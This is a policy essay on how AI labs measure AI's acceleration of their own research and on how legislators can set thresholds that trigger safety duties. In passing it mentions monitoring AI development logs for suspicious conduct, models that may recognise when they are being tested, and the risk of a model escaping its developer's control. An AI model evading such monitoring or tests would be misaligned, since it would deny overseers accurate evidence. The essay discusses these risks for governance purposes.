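OpenAI published figures for two of the four measures on 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing code that serves models (25 per cent).

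The 46 per cent success rate covers only the tasks that staff choose to give an agent, not all research, and staff presumably keep back tasks they expect it to fail. As agents improve, staff may also give them harder tasks, so the success rate could level off even as AI does more of the work.

Checking reduces the benefit too. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, the average task takes the person about two hours and seven minutes, a speed-up of 1.4. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, the person would be faster without the agent.

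OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An accountant could check this figure against usage logs, which makes it the easiest of the four to audit. But it measures research input rather than output. An agent that runs all night and achieves nothing adds to the total, while a price cut reduces it even if researchers use AI as before.

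Neither figure shows whether OpenAI's models were improving faster. OpenAI published better evidence four days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into a useful assistant. Here the text was OpenAI's own code.

METR calculated from the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. METR would have expected a slowdown, because under standard scaling laws each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

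Loss has an advantage over task counts because nobody has to choose the tasks or grade the answers. Its weakness as a trigger is that loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean useful abilities are growing seven times faster. The trend also can't show how much AI contributed, because better data, more compute and human ideas could all have lowered the loss.

OpenAI already considers the change serious. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

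### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

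Amdahl's law helps to explain how AI could write most of the code without a visible speed-up. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. If AI handled the other 12 per cent instantly and saved no time elsewhere, the coding would go only 1.14 times as fast. (AI surely saved some time on the remaining changes, so this understates the benefit, but coding is also only part of research.)

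The company's account then became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might have kept steady a trend that would otherwise have slowed. The newest models may also have been much more useful than those Google DeepMind had studied by October. Still, a measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and the index showed no acceleration. On that evidence, Google DeepMind had not reached its own threshold, regardless of how much of its code AI wrote.

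### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of any company's acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, studied the company from the inside from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

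METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
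| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, the company would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as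 before without AI's help.

Other causes are plausible because progress has sped up before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models reason before answering, and use more compute on each answer. One of its four metrics, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Measured progress can therefore depend on whether a test rewards what developers have recently worked on.

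METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. The extrapolation depends heavily on AI being the main cause of the speedup, since a one-off improvement in training methods would not compound in the same way.

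### Anthropic's risk reports and the declaration

Anthropic had assessed the same question in its own risk reports, which METR criticized twice. METR (2026) reviewed the February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after the release of the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6.

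The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold in April, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update. The report states that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure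 exceeded two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

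The dispute shows that a precise threshold works badly with an imprecise measure. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's later confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company with that much uncertainty can honestly report that it is below the threshold and be wrong. A rule could avoid this by imposing the duty once a company can no longer show that it is below the threshold. OpenAI took this approach with Astra's hacking ability.

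Anthropic changed its position in just over two weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended prospectus also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
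- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the declaration, Anthropic had reported in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. This is compatible with the declaration, which concerned the company's expected progress rather than a particular model. But the declaration didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

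Acting on a forecast was the right choice for safety, but the resulting duties were modest. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious conduct, and systematically check its models' behaviour. It also intends its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

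None of this requires Anthropic to slow down. Its policy promises a delay only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry in September to slow the pace of improvement (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### What outsiders could verify

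Securities law penalises misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to word the declaration carefully. That makes it somewhat more credible, but investors may also find it appealing that an AI company's progress is about to double. The public can't tell from the declaration alone whether the forecast was sound.

METR's assessment only partly fills that gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including forecasts for future models. Its stated reason, which is plausible, was to avoid helping other developers speed up. Unlike revenue figures, detailed proof that AI has accelerated research may also show rivals how to do the same.

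Outsiders can still test released models to see whether scores are rising faster, but these tests miss models that a company uses only internally and can't show why progress has changed. Outsiders can also study research done in public. METR's notes include an analysis of human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another of whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have become more frequent. Such studies show what AI can add to research in general, but not what it adds inside one company.

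An evaluator with access to a company's records could confirm spending from usage logs. It could also draw a random sample of research tasks, including those that staff never gave to an agent, and estimate how many AI could complete. This sampling would remove the selection problem in OpenAI's 46 per cent figure. Attribution would still be difficult. The cleanest test would make some randomly chosen teams work without the newest models for a few weeks, but METR's second trial with programmers showed how reluctant people are to give up a useful tool, and a company racing its competitors would be even more reluctant.

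Forecasts are easier to check if someone records them in advance. An evaluator that had seen Anthropic's predictions could keep them confidential and report how accurate they were a year later, when there would be less commercial reason for secrecy. The result would come too late to affect the November declaration, but it would show how far to trust the next one.

Anthropic's policy also requires outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic must show a nearly complete version of the report to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer publishes its own assessment and says whether the redactions are reasonable.

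The November declaration may not trigger this requirement, which depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model had crossed it. Anthropic does plan outside review of its risk reports after the threshold is met. It publishes those reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

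## Combining economic and capability triggers

Every measure misses some developers that another would catch, so most laws and proposals use more than one. A legislature can impose duties on developers that cross every threshold, or on those that cross any one of them. It can also use a cheap measure to decide which developers must take expensive tests, or presume that the duties apply to a developer until the developer proves otherwise.

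### How each arrangement changes the errors

Suppose a country has 20 AI developers, and 5 of them have dangerous models. A regulator has two tests, one based on spending and one on capability. Each test flags 80 per cent of the developers with dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. The tests are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

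| Rule | Dangerous developers caught, out of 5 | Harmless developers flagged, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both required | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Either sufficient | 4.8 | 5.4 |

These counts are averages, so they include fractions. If the law covers only developers that meet both tests, it catches 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 dangerous developers and flags 15 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 harmless ones. If meeting either test is enough, the law misses a dangerous developer only when both tests miss it, so it catches 5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 4.8. It leaves out a harmless developer only when neither test flags it, so it flags 15 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 5.4.

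Requiring either trigger instead of both therefore flags three more harmless developers for each extra dangerous one. That is a good trade-off if the duty is to file a report, but probably a bad one if it is to stop a release. The trade-off gets worse as dangerous developers become rarer. If only 5 of 200 developers were dangerous, the same change would flag 39 more harmless developers for each extra dangerous one.

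A cheap filter followed by a test is a version of "both required", but it saves the regulator money because only developers that pass the filter take the expensive test. The filter should be loose, since the test can't catch a dangerous developer that the filter has excluded. Suppose a filter lets through 98 per cent of dangerous developers and 60 per cent of harmless ones. About 14 of the 20 developers would then take the capability test, which would catch 3.9 dangerous developers and wrongly flag 1.8 harmless ones. Testing all 20 would catch 4 and wrongly flag 3, but at $5 million per test it would cost about $30 million more.

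A rebuttable presumption also starts with a cheap measure, but changes who has to prove the case. This matters because capability evidence is often unclear. Suppose the spending test has flagged 4 dangerous and 3 harmless developers, and capability tests then give these results:

| | Looks dangerous | Unclear | Looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous developers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless developers | 10% | 40% | 50% |

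If the regulator has to prove danger, the duties apply to 2.4 dangerous developers and 0.3 harmless ones. If developers have to prove safety, the duties apply to 3.6 dangerous developers and 1.5 harmless ones. The tests are the same, and the difference comes entirely from unclear results. Requiring developers to prove safety also gives them a reason to test well, because a developer with poor evidence keeps its duties.

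### Why two tests often fail together

In practice, measures are rarely independent. A laboratory that trains a capable model cheaply will tend to have low compute, low spending and low revenue, so a law that uses all three as triggers may miss it on each one for the same reason. Two capability tests can also fail together, for example if a model recognises both as tests or if neither covers a new kind of danger.

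The next table repeats the example with different correlations between the tests' errors. A correlation of 0 means the tests are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they make exactly the same errors.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required: dangerous caught | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Both required: harmless flagged | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Either sufficient: dangerous caught | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4 |
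| Either sufficient: harmless flagged | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3 |

The more two tests cover the same developers, the less it matters whether a law requires both or either. If they cover exactly the same developers, the second test adds nothing. A legislature that wants a second measure to catch additional dangerous developers should therefore choose one that misses different developers than the first. Spending and capability make a better pair than spending and revenue. A spending threshold would probably catch Safe Superintelligence, whose models outsiders can't test, while a capability test would catch Zhipu's cheaper GLM 5.3.

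### California's two designs

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and these measures miss cheap but capable models. The law addresses capability only once a developer qualifies, through that developer's own framework.

*Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an early draft of the bill that covered a model if it used more than 10^26 FLOP, or if its developer expected it to perform as well as a model that used that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have kept the law up to date as algorithms improved. The developer of a covered model could claim an exemption by determining that the model couldn't cause massive harm.

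Legislators later removed the exemption, and the essay criticises the removal for adding cost without improving safety. The criticism is fair for models that are clearly harmless. But each developer would have decided whether its own model qualified, so the exemption would have been only as reliable as the developer's tests.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can rebut this presumption, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act also has a second route for models that the presumption misses.

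When it submits its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that turned out mediocre could make this argument. If the Commission rejects it, the stricter duties apply, and the provider must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

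The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
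- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex lists capability evaluations alongside a measure of economic reach, without weighting them. Even if a model passes the 10,000-user mark, the Commission still has to judge whether its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This lets the Commission act on a cheap model that does unusually well in tests, or on an ordinary one that thousands of firms rely on. But a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can't be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate it. A provider whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

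The second route helps only if the Commission uses it. If regulators fall back on compute, as Caputo expects, the presumption will decide nearly every case. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has enforcement powers over these providers from 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### South Korea's separate triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses different measures to trigger different duties. Its safety duties apply above a compute threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. A developer above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry.

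Revenue and user numbers decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. A company without an office there has to do so if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

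Economic measures suit the duty to appoint a representative because the representative gives the government someone to contact and, if necessary, penalise, which matters most for companies with many Korean customers. Letting any one condition trigger the duty is sensible, since a company wrongly covered has to pay for a representative and little else. The safety duties, however, have the usual weaknesses of a compute threshold, and they don't cover a low-compute model even if it has a million users. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

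### The federal proposals in the United States

Congress hasn't passed a federal rule for frontier AI, but companies and advocacy groups have proposed several. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) followed about a week later with its Advanced AI Framework. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out its plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to replace the compute definition.

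Several of these plans depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

| Proposal | What decides coverage | What decides action | Who may revise the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Being among the "most capable" models, with no figure | A CAISI test before release, which can't block it | Left open |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Missing or poor assessments, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A federal agency, which reviews it every year |
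| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10^25 FLOP | A court's finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Congress |
| ARI's plan | At least 10^26 FLOP, and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Evaluation results, under federal minimum standards, and emergency orders | The regulator, on a fixed cycle |
| Center for Data Innovation's plan | Capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk | Not addressed | CAISI |

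A Senate bill may overtake all of them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing one in September, and that people involved considered it the only option with a chance before 2027.

### Who the proposals would cover

Anthropic's framework uses both kinds of combination, since a developer must pass the compute threshold and at least one of two financial ones. It corrects two faults in SB 53's revenue test by counting only revenue from AI, which excludes a supermarket's grocery sales, and by adding a spending option, which covers well-funded laboratories with no products to sell. Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (2025) suggested a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending.

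The three hypothetical developers from the discussion of spending thresholds show the effect. The framework would cover the start-up with $20 million in revenue because it spends $1.5 billion a year on research. It would not cover the retail group's AI arm unless the arm's AI products earned more than $500 million. The efficient laboratory, which trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the compute threshold but neither financial threshold, so the framework would not cover it however dangerous its model was.

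ARI's plan would cover the start-up and the retailer but not the efficient laboratory. Its compute and spending thresholds largely overlap, because a final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs close to $100 million on its own. Nearly any developer that passes the compute threshold will also pass the spending one once its experiments are counted. The spending condition therefore excludes few developers today, whether or not they need oversight, but it will start to matter as computing gets cheaper.

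The dispute in October was over Anthropic's lower compute threshold. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. At $1 per chip-hour, a final run of that size costs about $9 million, which many start-ups can afford.

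The financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework address much of his objection. A start-up would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending before the framework applied to it. But a successful company could reach the revenue threshold quickly, since one with $20 million in sales that tripled every year would pass $500 million in three years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended exemptions of this kind in August, saying that the company tries to slow down frontier developers while helping smaller competitors (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

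Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, which is also a good reason to set the compute threshold below the frontier. But the lower figure of 10^25 FLOP could cover too many harmless start-ups, as Sacks fears, and may still miss dangerous models. GLM-5, a capable Chinese model and the predecessor of GLM 5.3, probably fell below it.

The Center for Data Innovation draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. It cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first, Grok 3, did so only in February 2025. The Center wants CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and keep it up to date.

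That would tie the law more closely to the danger, but Congress would still need a simple measure to decide who must test. The think tank also wants to keep the category small and praises the EU for comparing models with the most advanced ones. But a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with others. One that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after 50 better models have appeared.

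OpenAI avoids these arguments in its blueprint by giving no figure. It says that the rules should not burden start-ups, but Khan (2026), in a line-by-line commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replies that this depends entirely on where the threshold sits and who pays for compliance. OpenAI also asks Congress to require periodic outside assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", including their internal use of models, but it leaves those thresholds for later too.

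### What would make the government act

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would have to let CAISI test its most capable models before release, publish the findings and explain its response. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would keep the blueprint's protection against indefinite delay, but a staff shortage at CAISI would not automatically let the developer proceed.

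Anthropic's framework describes ways for an agency to seek fines or stop further releases if a developer skipped its assessments, if an evaluator lacked independence or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. These conditions combine well because any one is enough for the agency to act. A developer couldn't avoid enforcement by testing badly, because poor testing would also be a violation.

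The draft bill is much narrower. Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, met SB 53's minimum for casualties or damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of all this.

A rule misses more dangerous cases when it requires every condition to be met, as in the example with two tests. Suppose a court must find that a risk is foreseeable, imminent, large enough and of a listed kind, and that it correctly recognises each of these in 80 per cent of truly dangerous cases. If its errors were independent, it would recognise all four in only 41 per cent of those cases. Real errors would overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but it is hard to avoid missing some extra cases.

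Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence.

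Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

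ARI's plan comes close to that. Senior officials could halt development, internal use or release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Halting first and going to court afterward is better when the harm can't be reversed, because people may die if an order comes too late, whereas a mistaken order would delay a developer by a few days.

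In ordinary cases, ARI would rely on capability thresholds. Each developer would define them in its safety framework, using evaluation results or model behaviour, and state when it would stop. The regulator would reject any framework below federal minimum standards, whereas SB 53 sets no such minimum.

A written trigger could restrain the government as well as developers. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria, so without a statutory rule, the government may apply an unwritten one.

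### Who could move the line

Any fixed figure will go out of date, and legislators often forget to provide for this. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned California that legislation would probably omit updating mechanisms unless someone championed them, and the final version of SB 1047 had largely omitted them. SB 53 requires a yearly recommendation on updates, but only the legislature can act on it. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months.

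Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later. The draft bill dropped much of that flexibility. Hashim reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and state laws on frontier AI would be overridden, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the wording on state laws.

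Giving an agency more freedom creates a different risk, that developers may influence how it measures AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with frontier developers, using figures the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. She also thinks there are few enough developers for the government to test them directly, instead of building a private industry of assessors.

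ARI would let the regulator revise coverage more freely than safety standards. The regulator could raise or lower the compute threshold to keep the rules focused on the frontier, and should eventually replace it with a capability definition written with CAISI's help. But it could never lower the margin of safety that the standards require, and it could add to the list of dangers but not remove any. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.
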